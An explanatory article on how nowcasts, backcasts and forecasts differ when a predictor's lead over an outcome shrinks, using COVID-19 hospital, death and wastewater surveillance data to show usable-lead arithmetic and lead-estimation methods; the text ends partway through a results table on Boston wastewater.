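# Nowcasting versus forecasting when the lag between predictors and outcomes shrinks

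## Forecasts, nowcasts and the dates that separate them

A forecast estimates something that has not happened yet. A nowcast estimates something that is happening now, or happened very recently, before the official figure is out. Health agencies, central banks and weather services produce both, often from the same data and with similar statistical methods. Many of these estimates rely on a predictor, a series that usually moves before the outcome. If the predictor no longer moves before the outcome, as can happen in a crisis, a calculation that used to produce a forecast produces only a nowcast, and its users may not notice.

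On Thursday 2 April 2020, near the top of Sweden's first wave of COVID-19, an official trying to judge the epidemic could count the hospital admissions so far, the deaths already in the statistics, and the calls that people with a cough or a fever had made to 1177, the national health line. Other events had happened but were not yet recorded. Only about 30% of the people who died of COVID-19 on 2 April appeared in the statistics within two working days, according to Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2020), in *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay*. At the peak of the wave, early counts suggested that deaths would level out at around 60 a day, but the complete reports, more than two weeks later, showed close to 120. Other events, such as hospital admissions on 16 April, were still in the future. The official also could not know that admissions in Östergötland, a county of about 465,000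 people, had just peaked for the wave at 4.9 a day per 100,000 residents, or roughly 23 patients. Spreco, Jöud and colleagues (2022), in *Nowcasting (Short-Term Forecasting) of COVID-19 Hospitalizations Using Syndromic Healthcare Data, Sweden, 2020*, could date that peak only afterwards.

### The terms on one timeline

The *forecast origin* is the date on which someone makes an estimate, using only data published by then. Here it is 2 April. The *target date* is the date the estimate is for, and the *horizon* is the target date minus the forecast origin. Estimates fall into three types, depending on whether the horizon is positive, zero or negative.

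| Target date | Horizon | Name of the estimate | What the official has on 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2020 | −7 days | backcast | Some death reports, with more still to come |
| 2 April 2020 | 0 days | nowcast | Hardly any death reports |
| 16 April 2020 | +14 days | forecast | No reports, only signs such as telephone calls |

A *backcast* is an estimate of a past period whose official figure is still missing or incomplete, but some researchers also call such estimates nowcasts. Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, define the horizon in the same way, yet call every estimate from the present day to 39 days back a nowcast. Economists often use the term for estimates of a quarter that has just ended.

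The *lead* of a predictor is how far ahead of the outcome it moves. The same interval is the outcome's lag, and the lead is negative if the outcome moves first. The *publication delay* of a figure is the time between the date it describes and its release. A predictor's *usable lead* is its lead minus its own publication delay.

Individual cases and deaths are reported after different delays, so their counts fill in gradually. In Ohio between April and September 2020, health departments reported 94% of COVID-19 cases within two weeks of the first symptoms and 98% within 30 days, according to *A Bayesian spatio-temporal nowcasting model for public health decision-making and surveillance* (Kline, Hyder and colleagues, 2021). Early in an epidemic, cases not yet reported can far outnumber those already reported. China had 301 confirmed cases on record on 22 January 2020, but *The Epidemiological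 Characteristics of an Outbreak of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Diseases (COVID-19)* (2020) later reported that about 7,000 people whose infections were eventually confirmed had fallen ill by 20 January.

The spread of reporting delays can also change over time. Only about 10% of the Swedish deaths of 18 May 2020 were reported within two working days, compared with 30% for 2 April, plausibly because a growing share of deaths occurred in elderly care, where reports took longer. Twelve deaths reported within two working days would have implied a total of about 40 in early April and about 120 in mid-May.

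A *data vintage* is a series as it stood on a given day, before later revisions. Vintages mattered in Germany in late 2021, when the government tied the level of restrictions to COVID-19 hospitalizations per 100,000 people over seven days and applied thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 to the first published value. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) found in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* that this value covered only 50–60% of the hospitalizations eventually recorded. Coverage was around 85% after 14 days, and corrections after day 70 still added more than 3%. A first value of 3 therefore meant a final value of 5 or 6. For the same first value, the final value was less than 4 in Bremen, where same-day coverage exceeded 75%, and more than 6 in Saxony, where it was below 50%.

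Testing an estimate fairly requires the data vintage that existed at the forecast origin, which agencies do not always keep. *Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay*, a study of Sweden and the UK, points out that the Swedish agency published daily snapshots and that researchers could calculate reporting delays only from an archive of them.

A *baseline* is a simple method that a useful model must beat, such as repeating the last published value. Amaral and colleagues use an even simpler one for German hospitalizations, which treats the incomplete count as complete. *Skill* is the share of the baseline's error that a model removes, or 1 minus the model's error divided by the baseline's. If the baseline is off by 20 patients and the model by 5, the skill is 0.75.

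### Where the word comes from

The term "nowcast" comes from weather prediction. In 1981, Keith Browning defined nowcasting as a detailed description of the current weather together with a prediction of changes over the next few hours, according to *Nowcasting Guidelines* (Schmid, Wang and Harou, 2019). In 2010, a working group of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) set the range as the present to six hours ahead, and WMO's *2.3 Nowcasting / Very Short-Range Forecasting* (2025) uses the same range. Most of that range lies in the future, so it would count as forecasting if the two terms were separated by whether the predicted time is later than the present.

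Economists adopted the word "nowcasting" for a different problem. Weather forecasters know what the weather is today, but economists have to forecast the present and even the recent past, as Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues (2012) put it in *Nowcasting with Daily Data*. The first official estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States or the United Kingdom comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and the euro area's comes out two to three weeks after that. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, therefore define the task as predicting "the present, the very near future and the very recent past". *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* (2026), which tests language models on economic indicators, leaves out the near future and defines the task as predicting the current or just-completed period before the official release.

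In epidemiology, nowcasting focuses on the past. Kline and colleagues contrast forecasting, which concerns what could happen, with nowcasting, which concerns what has already happened but has not yet been reported. Insurers have long faced the same problem with accidents that have happened but whose claims have not yet been filed. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) treats unreported claims and unreported infections as the same statistical problem. Wolffram and colleagues trace the methods for handling preliminary counts back to insurance.

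So "nowcast" covers horizons of plus six hours in one field and minus 39 days in another, and the range can be wider within a single paper. Hopp (2021), in *Performance of LSTM Neural Networks in Nowcasting during the COVID-19 Crisis*, estimated world exports for each quarter from 100 days before a reference date in the quarter's last month to 100 days after it, and called all of the estimates nowcasts. To know what such an estimate can do, a reader has to look for the forecast origin and the target date.

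### Two ways to make a nowcast

One way to nowcast is to complete a partial count of the outcome itself. The Swedish, German and Ohio estimates do this. Some of the deaths, hospitalizations or cases for a given day are already on record, and the analyst uses past reporting delays to estimate how many are missing. This method works only for dates on which events have already occurred, so its horizon is zero or negative. It depends on reporting habits staying the same, or changing in a way the analyst can see.

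The other way is to infer the outcome from a different series that comes out faster. Nobody publishes a partial count of GDP, but monthly figures for consumption and industrial output appear before the quarterly total, and business surveys appear earlier still. The estimate depends on a stable relation between the two series. The method can produce a forecast if the faster series also moves ahead of the outcome, but only a nowcast if the two move at the same time, as happens when a leading predictor loses its lead.

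The two can be combined. Bergström, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nowcasting with leading indicators applied to COVID-19 fatalities in Sweden*, added series such as reported cases to the partial death counts. In either form, a nowcast differs from a forecast with a horizon of zero because it uses some data from the target period. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2009) make this point in *Nowcasting is not Just Contemporaneous Forecasting*. They also warn that a sudden shift in the average level of a series can make a nowcast fail, just as it can a forecast, so an analyst has to test for such shifts in whatever data have already arrived.

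### A "nowcast" fourteen days ahead

The study of Östergötland by Spreco and colleagues has "nowcasting" in its title, followed by "short-term forecasting" in brackets, but by the definitions above it is a forecast. The county's healthcare managers needed 14 to 21 days' notice to move staff and beds, and the researchers tried to provide it using calls to the 1177 telephone line. They chose two of the complaints that the line's nurses record, cough and fever in adults, because early Chinese reports listed these as the most common symptoms of COVID-19.

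Each day the researchers smoothed the calls and the admissions with a seven-day average and looked back over the previous four weeks. For each complaint they tried every lag from 14 to 21 days and kept the one at which calls and later admissions correlated best. Then they scaled the calls to the size of the admissions. With *L* for the chosen lag:

predicted admissions on day *t* = calls on day (*t* − *L*) × (admissions over 14 days ÷ calls over the 14 days lying *L* days earlier)

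They fixed the procedure and the rules for judging it on 20 March 2020, sent the managers an estimate every day from 22 March, and changed nothing until 30 June. That makes the error figures more trustworthy than those of a model tuned after the outcomes were known. The errors below are average percentage errors over the days each estimate covered, and the ranges come from the study's weekly results.

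| Dates of the estimates | Admissions per day per 100,000 | Error, cough calls | Correlation, cough calls | Error, fever calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise: 22 March–4 April | 1.8–4.9 | 28%, falling to 3% | 0.86 to 0.98 | 14–47% |
| Peak: 5–25 April | 2.1–4.5 | 4–9% | 0.74 to 0.97 | 15–52% |
| Decline: 26 April–16 May | 1.1–2.1 | 7–17% | 0.46 to 0.91 | 8–13% |
| Tail: 17 May–30 June | 0.5–1.1 | 15–55% | −0.87 to 0.58 | 9–34% |

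Spreco and colleagues required a correlation above 0.80 and an error below 20%. They judged the cough calls satisfactory until admissions fell below 1.5 per 100,000 in mid-May. That is generous on correlation, which stayed under 0.80 on every day of the week from 26 April. Fever calls performed badly during the rise and the peak, which the researchers attributed to influenza also causing fever calls that spring. From late April, though, their errors were about as small as those of the cough calls, and later clearly smaller.

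The study has no baseline, but its data allow a rough one. Repeating the 2 April admissions figure as the forecast for 12–16 April would have overshot by at least half. The cough estimates made that week missed by 3–5% on average, so the calls did provide advance information around the turn of the wave. By late May they no longer did. Admissions then stayed between 0.8 and 1.1 per 100,000 until mid-June, so repeating the last value could hardly have missed by more than 40%, and would usually have missed by far less, while the cough estimates made between 24 and 30 May missed by 38–47%. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the errors, because the county was admitting only two to five patients a day and a 40% error amounts to one or two of them.

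The choice of lag is more of a problem. For fever calls the best lag was 14 days throughout, and for cough calls it was 14 days on all but three days in March. Fourteen days was the shortest lag the researchers allowed, so the true best lag may well have been shorter. The dates of the peaks also suggest this, since cough calls peaked on 21 March and admissions peaked 12 days later, on 2 April. If the lead had shrunk further in May, the procedure would still have selected 14 days, and the only sign would have been larger errors. Low counts and a changing mix of callers would also have made the errors larger, so we cannot tell the cause from these figures.

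A lead of two days instead of 14 would not have given the managers in Östergötland the time they had asked for. When a predictor no longer moves before the outcome, its remaining value depends largely on how late the official figure is. *Nowcasting Italian Municipal Income with Nightlights* (2026) finds a median correlation of about zero between the brightness of a municipality's lights at night, as recorded by satellite, and its income the following year. The study therefore estimates income for the same year as the lights instead of forecasting it. The satellite data arrive within three weeks of the month they describe, while the income figures, which come from tax declarations, follow 12 to 18 months later.

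## Calculating how far ahead a predictor is useful

The comparison of delays that makes night-time lights useful for estimating income works for any predictor, and it takes only addition and subtraction.

Call the forecast origin *T*, and suppose that the outcome on any date *t* depends on the predictor *L* days earlier. If the predictor's figures come out *dx* days after the date they describe, the newest figure available at the origin describes the date *T* − *dx*. It bears on the outcome *L* days after that, on *T* − *dx* + *L*. Every later outcome depends on a predictor value that is not out yet. The furthest horizon that the predictor informs directly is therefore

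usable lead = *L* − *dx*

The outcome has a publication delay too, *dy*, so the official series stops at *T* − *dy*. The predictor adds information only about later dates, and the number of those it covers is

unpublished days covered = *L* − *dx* + *dy*

If the usable lead is above zero, the predictor supports a forecast. If it is zero or negative but greater than −*dy*, the predictor supports only a nowcast or a backcast. At −*dy* or below, the official series already covers every date the predictor could inform, so the predictor adds nothing, except perhaps a hint about later revisions.

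If the forecast origin is 20 June, a predictor series with a three-day delay ends on 17 June, and an official outcome series with a seven-day delay ends on 13 June.

| Lead | Usable lead | Last date informed | Unpublished days covered | What the predictor supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7 days | 27 June | 14 (14–27 June) | A forecast up to a week ahead |
| 2 days | −1 day | 19 June | 6 (14–19 June) | A backcast that ends yesterday |
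| −4 days | −7 days | 13 June | 0 | Nothing new |

With a lead of two days and a reporting delay of three, the predictor cannot forecast future outcomes, but a hospital manager who waits a week for official counts may still want its estimates for six days whose counts are unpublished. The predictor becomes useless only when it trails the outcome by four days, the difference between the two delays. If it trailed by three days, it would still cover one unpublished day.

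### Delays in real data

Some researchers use predictors that trail the outcome. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani, 2021) estimated how many people in each US state and in the 200 largest counties fell ill each day, counting only infections that would eventually appear in case reports. Its main predictor was the daily number of newly reported cases. Reports typically come 5 to 10 days after symptoms, and the paper assumes a delay of at least one day, so even the fastest reports have a lead of −1 day. Publication took another day, which made the usable lead −2 days. Adding faster series, such as Google searches for loss of smell or taste, moved it to −1. The gain is small, but the only national file with dates of first symptoms came out monthly and was incomplete. In September 2021 it held about 30 million cases, when local health authorities had counted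 about 40 million.

English hospital admissions are a harder case for a predictor, because each hospital trust reported its admissions by 11 o'clock the next morning. With an outcome delay of one day, a source that is two days late needs a lead of at least two days to add anything. *Understanding the leading indicators of hospital admissions from COVID-19 across successive waves* (Mellor, Overton and colleagues, 2023) lists delays of one day for Google searches and two days for calls and online queries to NHS 111, the non-emergency health line. In most places these two sources moved 5 to 20 days before admissions. For NHS 111, a five-day lead leaves three usable days. The public health staff the researchers consulted wanted 14 days to act, which would require a 16-day lead from NHS 111.

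Before any analysis, Mellor and colleagues also discarded every source that arrived more than a week late or lagged behind admissions. This screen removes nothing useful when the outcome is published the next day, but it could have removed useful sources for the Swedish deaths of 2020, which took weeks to be reported in full.

When a predictor is released weekly, its delay depends on the day of the week. The English COVID-19 app's figures were two or three days old on the day they came out, and eight or nine days old on the day before the next release. A forecaster who needs an estimate every day should plan for the longer delay.

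Researchers sometimes leave the predictor's delay out altogether. Many studies of coronavirus in sewage assign each result to the day of sampling, although the laboratory reported it later, as Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making waves*. They worked out how much warning sewage could give in a community where everyone with symptoms gets a test at once, and arrived at a range from four days ahead of the clinical results to six days behind them. The formula above reproduces both ends:

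- Infected people shed the virus two days before symptoms, the sewage result takes one day and the clinical result three: 2 − 1 + 3 = 4.
- Shedding starts three days after symptoms, the sewage result takes three days and the clinical result comes the same day: −3 − 3 + 0 = −6.

Even in the favourable case, the usable lead is only one day. The other three days of warning come from slow clinical reporting, so sewage data are more useful where tests are scarce. The assumption of two days of early shedding is also optimistic. In the animal experiments that Bibby and colleagues reviewed, virus appeared in stool before fever in two of 12 monkeys, and by only about a day.

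Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* that sewage samples took a median of 14 days to reach the national database in 2022, and seven days in 2023 and 2024. For a hypothetical outcome that follows the sewage signal by 10 days, this improvement would raise the usable lead (the 10 days minus the delay) from −4 to 3 days and turn a backcast into a forecast. The median is a lenient choice of delay, because a quarter of the samples in 2024 took 10 days or more, according to the accompanying table, *Characteristics of samples submitted to the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States*. Anyone who needs three quarters of the samples before making an estimate would have to subtract 10 days instead, leaving a usable lead of zero.

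### How accuracy falls beyond the usable lead

The rule gives the last date that a predictor informs directly. How much accuracy remains after that date depends on how persistent the predictor is. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) describes the extreme case, in which the outcome depends on the previous period's value of a predictor whose values are unrelated to one another. The predictor helps one period ahead, but the best forecast two periods ahead is the long-run average, so the maximum informative horizon is one period.

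Most predictors are steadier than that, and a small model shows how much difference it makes. Take weekly data in which

*y*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − *L*) + noise

The predictor *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.2, so the outcome *y* has a variance of 1.2. The correlation between one week's *x* and the next week's is 0.8. Because *x* is published without delay, the usable lead equals *L*.

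Up to the usable lead, the forecaster already has the value of *x* that matters, and only the noise is left as error, with a variance of 0.2. Beyond the usable lead by *k* weeks, the forecaster has to predict *x* as well. Each week *x* keeps 0.8 of its previous value and adds a random change, so the best prediction *k* weeks on is 0.8^*k* times the latest value. That prediction has a variance of 0.8^(2*k*). Since *x* has a variance of 1 in total, the unpredicted part has a variance of 1 − 0.8^(2*k*), and the noise comes on top:

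error variance = 1 − 0.8^(2*k*) + 0.2

Dividing the error variance by the outcome's variance, 1.2, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the outcome's variance that the forecast explains. This share equals the forecast's skill measured in squared errors, with the long-run average as the baseline. For a two-week forecast with no lead, *k* is 2, the error variance is 0.79 and the share explained is 34%.

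| True lead and method | This week | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks, best forecast | 83% | 83% | 83% | 53% |
| 1 week, best forecast | 83% | 83% | 53% | 34% |
| None, best forecast | 83% | 53% | 34% | 22% |
| None, model still using the two-week lag | 23% | 23% | 23% | 15% |

Each week of lost lead makes the decline begin at a horizon one week shorter. A one-week publication delay for *x* would have the same effect, and would also reduce the share the nowcast explains to 53% in the row with no lead. Without a delay, the nowcast explains 83% at every lead, as long as the forecaster knows the lead.

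The share explained would fall more slowly for a steadier predictor. With a week-to-week correlation of 0.95 and no lead, a two-week forecast would still explain 68%. With a correlation of 0.5, it would explain 5%, which is close to Breitung and Knüppel's extreme case.

The percentages for the best forecasts are ceilings. A better model can bring a forecast closer to them, but only additional data can raise them. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) proves a general version of this for log loss, which penalizes a forecast more the less probability it gave to what happened. The most that any method can gain over forecasting the long-run distribution of outcomes is the mutual information between the future outcome and the available data, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

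Catt calls the horizons at which this ceiling exceeds a chosen threshold the "informative horizon set", and leaves the threshold to the forecaster because it depends on the consequences of an error. In the example, if a forecast has to explain at least 30% of the variance to be worth making, the set extends four weeks ahead when the predictor leads by two weeks, and two weeks ahead when it has no lead. The set can have gaps, because a seasonal series can be easier to predict 12 months ahead than eight. It also describes a stable process. When relationships are changing, as in a crisis, the ceiling applies only to the date for which it was calculated.

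In economics, a forecast's content horizon is the point beyond which it is no more informative than the long-run average. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada paper, says that weather services rarely publish routine forecasts beyond this horizon, but that there is little agreement on where it lies for economic variables. Breitung and Knüppel tested the average forecasts of a panel of professional forecasters for the G7 countries and the euro area, and found that the GDP growth forecasts were informative for only about two quarters ahead.

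How far ahead a predictor is useful depends partly on how the outcome is defined. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier work in which forecasts of quarter-on-quarter growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while forecasts of year-on-year growth were informative for about four quarters. The longer horizon is partly an artefact, because a forecast of next quarter's year-on-year growth covers four quarters of change, three of which are already over. Forecasts of the seven-day totals common in epidemiology can also include days that have already passed, so a forecaster should measure the horizon by the part of the total that is still unknown.

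### The cost of keeping an outdated lag

Suppose the lead in the weekly example has fallen from two weeks to zero and nobody has noticed. The model still uses this week's *x*, with its old coefficient of 1, to forecast *y* two weeks ahead. But *y* in two weeks now depends on *x* in two weeks, so the forecast error is the change in *x* over those two weeks plus the noise. The variance of a two-week change in *x* is 2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.72. With the noise, the error variance is 0.92, and the model explains 23% of the outcome's variance, down from 83%.

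Re-estimating the model on data from the new regime would lower the coefficient from 1 to 0.64 and raise the share of variance explained to 34%. This would recover 11 of the 60 percentage points lost. Re-estimation cannot recover the other 49, which were lost because the lead shrank. With a less steady predictor, whose week-to-week correlation is 0.7, the outdated model's error variance is 1.22, slightly worse than predicting the long-run average every week. A re-estimated model would still explain 20% of the variance.

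The model's uncertainty range is also too narrow, because it is still based on an error variance of 0.2. If errors are normally distributed, its 95% range contains the outcome only about 64% of the time.

These averages cover both calm and turbulent weeks, so they understate the error at a turning point. Because the error equals the coming change in *x*, it is small while *x* is changing little. If *x* then rises by two standard deviations in a fortnight, the forecast is too low by the same amount, which is more than four times the error its users are used to.

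Once the lead has gone, the model still produces a good estimate but gives it the wrong date. Its "in two weeks" figure is this week's *x*, which is now the best available estimate of this week's *y* and explains 83% of its variance. Its "this week" figure is based on *x* from two weeks ago and explains 23%. Someone who knew that the lead had gone could recover most of the lost accuracy for the present by relabeling the first figure as this week's estimate, but this would not restore the accuracy of the two-week forecast.

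### What remains beyond the usable lead

A forecaster who needs a longer horizon than the usable lead can forecast the predictor itself, use the outcome's own history, or assume a future path for the predictor.

The formula for the error variance already includes a forecast of the predictor, since it multiplies the latest *x* by 0.8 for each week ahead. Castle and colleagues do this on a larger scale for euro-area GDP, forecasting every monthly series that comes out late before using it in the nowcast. In the weekly example, forecasting *x* and then converting it into *y* is equivalent to regressing *y* directly on the *x* of two weeks earlier, which yields the coefficient of 0.64 without a separate forecast of *x*. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* presents the direct version as the practical one, because every predictor value it needs is already available. It also warns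 that predicting the predictors can be harder than predicting the outcome without them.

The same chapter distinguishes *ex ante* forecasts, which use only information available at the time, from *ex post* forecasts, which use the predictor values that came in later. With no lead, an *ex post* test of the weekly example would give 83% at every horizon, because the model is given the future *x*. The *ex ante* figure two weeks ahead is 34%. Comparing the two still helps find the source of an error. The *ex ante* error variance is 0.79, of which 0.59, about three quarters, comes from the unpredicted part of *x*.

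A predictor has to improve on what the outcome's own history already predicts. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, an indicator counts as leading only if it reduces the error of a forecast that already uses everything else known at the forecast origin. In the weekly example, if the outcome is published without delay, its past values explain about 29% of the variance two weeks ahead. Adding a predictor with a two-week lead raises that to 83%, while adding one with no lead raises it to 34%. If the outcome is published a week late, its history explains only about 19%, so the predictor keeps more of its value. A forecaster can also use both sources, as Jahja and colleagues did when they combined a model of past infection rates with five models built on outside series, such as medical claims and a survey of symptoms.

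A scenario replaces the unknown future of the predictor with an assumption. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a page of an online textbook, notes that each scenario may have a low probability of occurring, whereas a forecast should describe a likely outcome. Scenarios make most sense when someone controls the predictor. OTexts' *Lagged predictors* uses a US company's television advertising to model the number of insurance quotations it provides each month. Each unit of advertising adds 1.256 units of quotations in the same month and 0.162 in the next, so only about 11% of the effect comes a month later. The company can still plan 20 months ahead by assuming that it will spend 8 units every month, because it decides its own spending, whereas a hospital doesn't control how many people will call a health line.

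The uncertainty range around a scenario is easy to misread because it is calculated as if the assumed predictor values were certain. If a planner in the weekly example assumes that *x* will be 2 in two weeks, the model predicts an outcome of 2 with a 95% range of plus or minus 0.9. An actual two-week forecast with no lead has a range of plus or minus 1.7.

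## Measuring a predictor's lead and noticing when it shrinks

Calculating the usable lead requires an estimate of the lead itself from past data. These estimates can differ widely for the same kind of predictor. Bibby and colleagues list studies in which coronavirus in sewage ran anywhere from zero days to three weeks ahead of clinical data. Places and periods differ, but researchers also align the two series in different ways, and some methods produce a lead where none exists.

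A careful estimate takes six steps:

1. Give each observation the date on which the event happened, not the date of its report.
2. Subtract the slow trend from both series.
3. Compute the correlation between them at each shift, from the predictor well ahead of the outcome to well behind it.
4. Put an interval around the shift with the highest correlation.
5. Repeat the calculation in a window that moves through time.
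6. Test whether the lead changes by more than chance would produce.

A positive shift means that the predictor moves first, although many wastewater studies use the opposite sign.

### Dating both series by event

The event date of a COVID-19 case is the day symptoms began or, if that is unknown, the day of the swab. For sewage, it is the day of sampling, which is slightly late because sewage can take up to 35 hours to reach the sampling point, according to Bibby and colleagues. Comparing sewage by sampling day with cases by result day adds the laboratory's turnaround time to the sewage's apparent lead. If a swab takes five days to process, the sewage appears to lead by five days even if both samples were taken on the same day.

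Data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) show how large this effect can be. Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues (2023), in *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, measured how far various indicators led or trailed hospital admissions. Deaths from death certificates, which carry the date of death, trailed admissions by 8 days. The death counts that CDC compiled from local health authorities, which carry the date of the report, trailed by 21 days. A predictor that moved on the same day as deaths would therefore appear to lead the CDC-compiled counts by about 13 days.

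A predictor's measured lead depends on the outcome it is compared with, even when the dates are sound. In Ohio in the winter of 2023–24, the correlation between sewage and reported cases rose from 0.88 with no shift to 0.96 with sewage two weeks ahead, according to *Identification of Statewide Hotspots for Respiratory Disease Targets Using Wastewater Monitoring Data*. When the same sewage series was compared with positive tests, the correlation was highest with no shift, at 0.96, and fell to 0.86 at two weeks. The case figures included suspected and probable cases from the monitored areas, while the positive tests came from participating laboratories across the state. An analyst who reports a predictor's lead should therefore name the outcome series.

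### Removing the trend and comparing shifts

The standard way to estimate the lead is *cross-correlation*. For a shift of *s* days, the analyst pairs the outcome on each day *t* with the predictor on day *t* − *s* and computes the correlation between them. The analyst repeats this for every *s* in a chosen range, and the shift with the highest correlation is the estimated lead. Most wastewater studies correlate ranks instead of raw values, because the relationship between cases and the amount of virus may not be linear.

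A predictor's lead is hard to measure because an epidemic wave lasts for months and the lead for days. If both series are high in January and low in June, they correlate well whether the analyst shifts one by two days or seven. In *Using detrending to assess SARS-CoV-2 wastewater loads as a leading indicator*, Hoffman, Holcomb and colleagues compared SARS-CoV-2 loads in sewage with cases at 20 treatment plants in North Carolina between January and October 2021, at shifts of up to seven days in either direction. At 18 of the plants, they could not identify a lead from the series before detrending because the correlation was significant at every shift. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Rural Kentucky, 2021–2023* similarly reports significant correlations across most shifts at seven of ten sites.

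Hoffman and colleagues removed the trend by subtracting a weighted average of the surrounding observations. An observation *d* days away gets a weight proportional to

exp(−3*d* / *T*)

where *T* is the smoothing range. At a distance of *T* days the weight has fallen to about 5% of its value at the date itself. Subtracting this average leaves the fluctuations that last less than about *T*.

The choice of *T* affects which correlations are significant. At one plant in Charlotte, a range of 16 weeks gave significant correlations at every shift. With eight weeks, they were significant only when sewage led by zero to three days, and the highest was 0.40. Ranges of four and two weeks removed so much that no run of shifts was significant. Hoffman and colleagues accepted a lead if the significant shifts formed a run of two to six days that included the highest correlation, and they used the shortest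 range that met this rule.

With this method, sewage led cases at 11 plants, by a median of six days. It trailed them at four plants, by a median of 3.5 days, and the result was inconclusive at the other five. The detrending clearly helped, but there are reasons to doubt the six-day lead. The procedure computes 75 correlations per plant (five smoothing ranges and 15 shifts), and six days is close to the end of the range of shifts. Two of the three Charlotte plants showed a lead and the third a lag. The researchers also dated cases by the start of symptoms where they knew it, but Bibby and colleagues concluded that infected people rarely shed the virus in stool more than two days before symptoms. A six-day lead is plausible only if many cases were dated later, such as by the day of the swab.

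### Putting an interval around the best shift

The curve of correlation against time shift is often nearly flat at its peak. In Sweden in 2023 and 2024, the median correlation between sewage and cases at 19 plants was 0.80 with no shift and 0.79 with sewage either a week ahead or a week behind, according to *Evaluation of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 surveillance for monitoring COVID-19 trends and early warning*. The correlation was highest with no shift at 11 plants, with sewage ahead at five and with sewage behind at three. Small random errors could produce this split even if every plant had the same lead. Cases were also rising in only seven of the 72 weeks, so the data provide little evidence about the phase in which people most need a warning.

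*Temporal dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 detection in wastewater and population infection trends* reports that, in one zone of Mexico City, the shift with the highest correlation was four days in the first period, minus three in the second and six in the third. Judged by that shift alone, the lead disappeared and then returned. But in the first period, the correlations at three, four and five days were 0.498, 0.498 and 0.496, and differences that small cannot establish a lead of exactly four days.

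A Californian study of other viruses, *Correlations between Wastewater Concentrations of Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses*, used a simple safeguard. It kept every shift whose correlation was within 0.05 of the highest, and inferred a lead only if all of these shifts were on the same side of zero. By that rule, the Swedish medians show no lead in either direction. However, the 0.05 margin is the same for 20 observations as for 2,000, so it does not measure uncertainty.

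The *bootstrap* measures how uncertain an estimated lead is. In its ordinary form, the analyst draws observations at random from the data, with repetition, until the new sample is as long as the original, then recomputes the estimate and repeats this many times. The wider the spread of the results, the more uncertain the estimate. With daily or weekly series this spread is too narrow, because neighbouring observations resemble each other and random draws destroy that resemblance. A *block bootstrap* preserves most of the resemblance by drawing runs of consecutive observations.

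To put an interval around a lead, the analyst can build a table with one row per date, containing that date's outcome and the predictor at every shift. The analyst draws blocks of rows to make each new sample, which keeps each outcome with its own shifted predictors. For each sample, the analyst computes the whole curve and records the best shift. After 1,000 samples, the middle 95% of the recorded shifts forms the interval. If it includes zero, the data do not establish a lead.

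When neighbouring observations resemble each other, the correlation between two series must be much larger to be significant. Suppose that two unrelated weekly series each have a correlation of 0.8 from one week to the next, like the predictor in the earlier weekly example. By the usual approximation, 52 weeks of such data carry as much information about the correlation between the series as 52 × (1 − 0.8²) ÷ (1 + 0.8²), or about 11, independent weeks. The correlation then has to exceed 0.58 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. A test that treats the weeks as independent uses a threshold of 0.27, which the two unrelated series would exceed about 36% of the time at any single shift.

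### How the lead shrank in Massachusetts

The clearest measurement of a vanishing lead comes from the Deer Island treatment plant, which serves about 2.3 million people in the Boston area. In *Metrics to relate COVID-19 wastewater data to clinical testing dynamics*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared 700 wastewater samples from March 2020 to May 2021 with new cases in the three counties the plant mainly serves. They split the series at 15 August 2020, roughly halfway between the end of the first wave and the start of the second, and estimated the lead in each part by two methods.

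The first method was a *delay-distribution model*, which assumes that the delay between a person's virus reaching the sewage and that person's clinical test varies from case to case. Xiao and colleagues assumed that the delays follow a normal distribution and looked for its mean and standard deviation by *approximate Bayesian computation*, a method that works by simulation:

1. Draw a possible mean and standard deviation from a wide range of values centred on a mean delay of zero.
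2. Move every recorded case by a random delay from that distribution, which gives a simulated sewage curve.
3. Compare the simulated curve with the measured one, and keep the two values if the average squared difference is below a cutoff.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The values kept show which delays are compatible with the data.

The model allowed negative delays, so its estimate could also place cases first. It makes the simplifying assumption that each person's virus reaches the sewage on a single day. Xiao and colleagues set the cutoff to keep 10–20% of the draws. A looser cutoff widens the interval and pulls the estimate towards the starting value of zero.

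The second method was a *transfer function*, a set of weights that turns one series into another:

cases on day *t* = *w*(0) × sewage on day *t* + *w*(1) × sewage on day *t* − 1 + *w*(2) × sewage on day *t* − 2 + …

If most of the weight is on *w*(3), cases follow sewage by three days. If the weights are spread over several weeks, some infections show up in the case counts quickly and others much later. Xiao and colleagues described the weights with a flexible curve, the beta distribution, and chose the version that best reproduced the logarithm of the case counts.

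| Estimate | Before 15 August 2020 | From 15 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lead of sewage, delay model | 6.2 days (95% interval 2.7 to 10.1) | −1.0 days (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| Standard deviation of the delays | 2.7 days (0.1 to 6.7) | 3.5 days (0.2 to 8.4) |
| Shape of the transfer function | Broad, with a peak near 3 days, a long tail and an average of 10 days | Sharp peak near 1 day |

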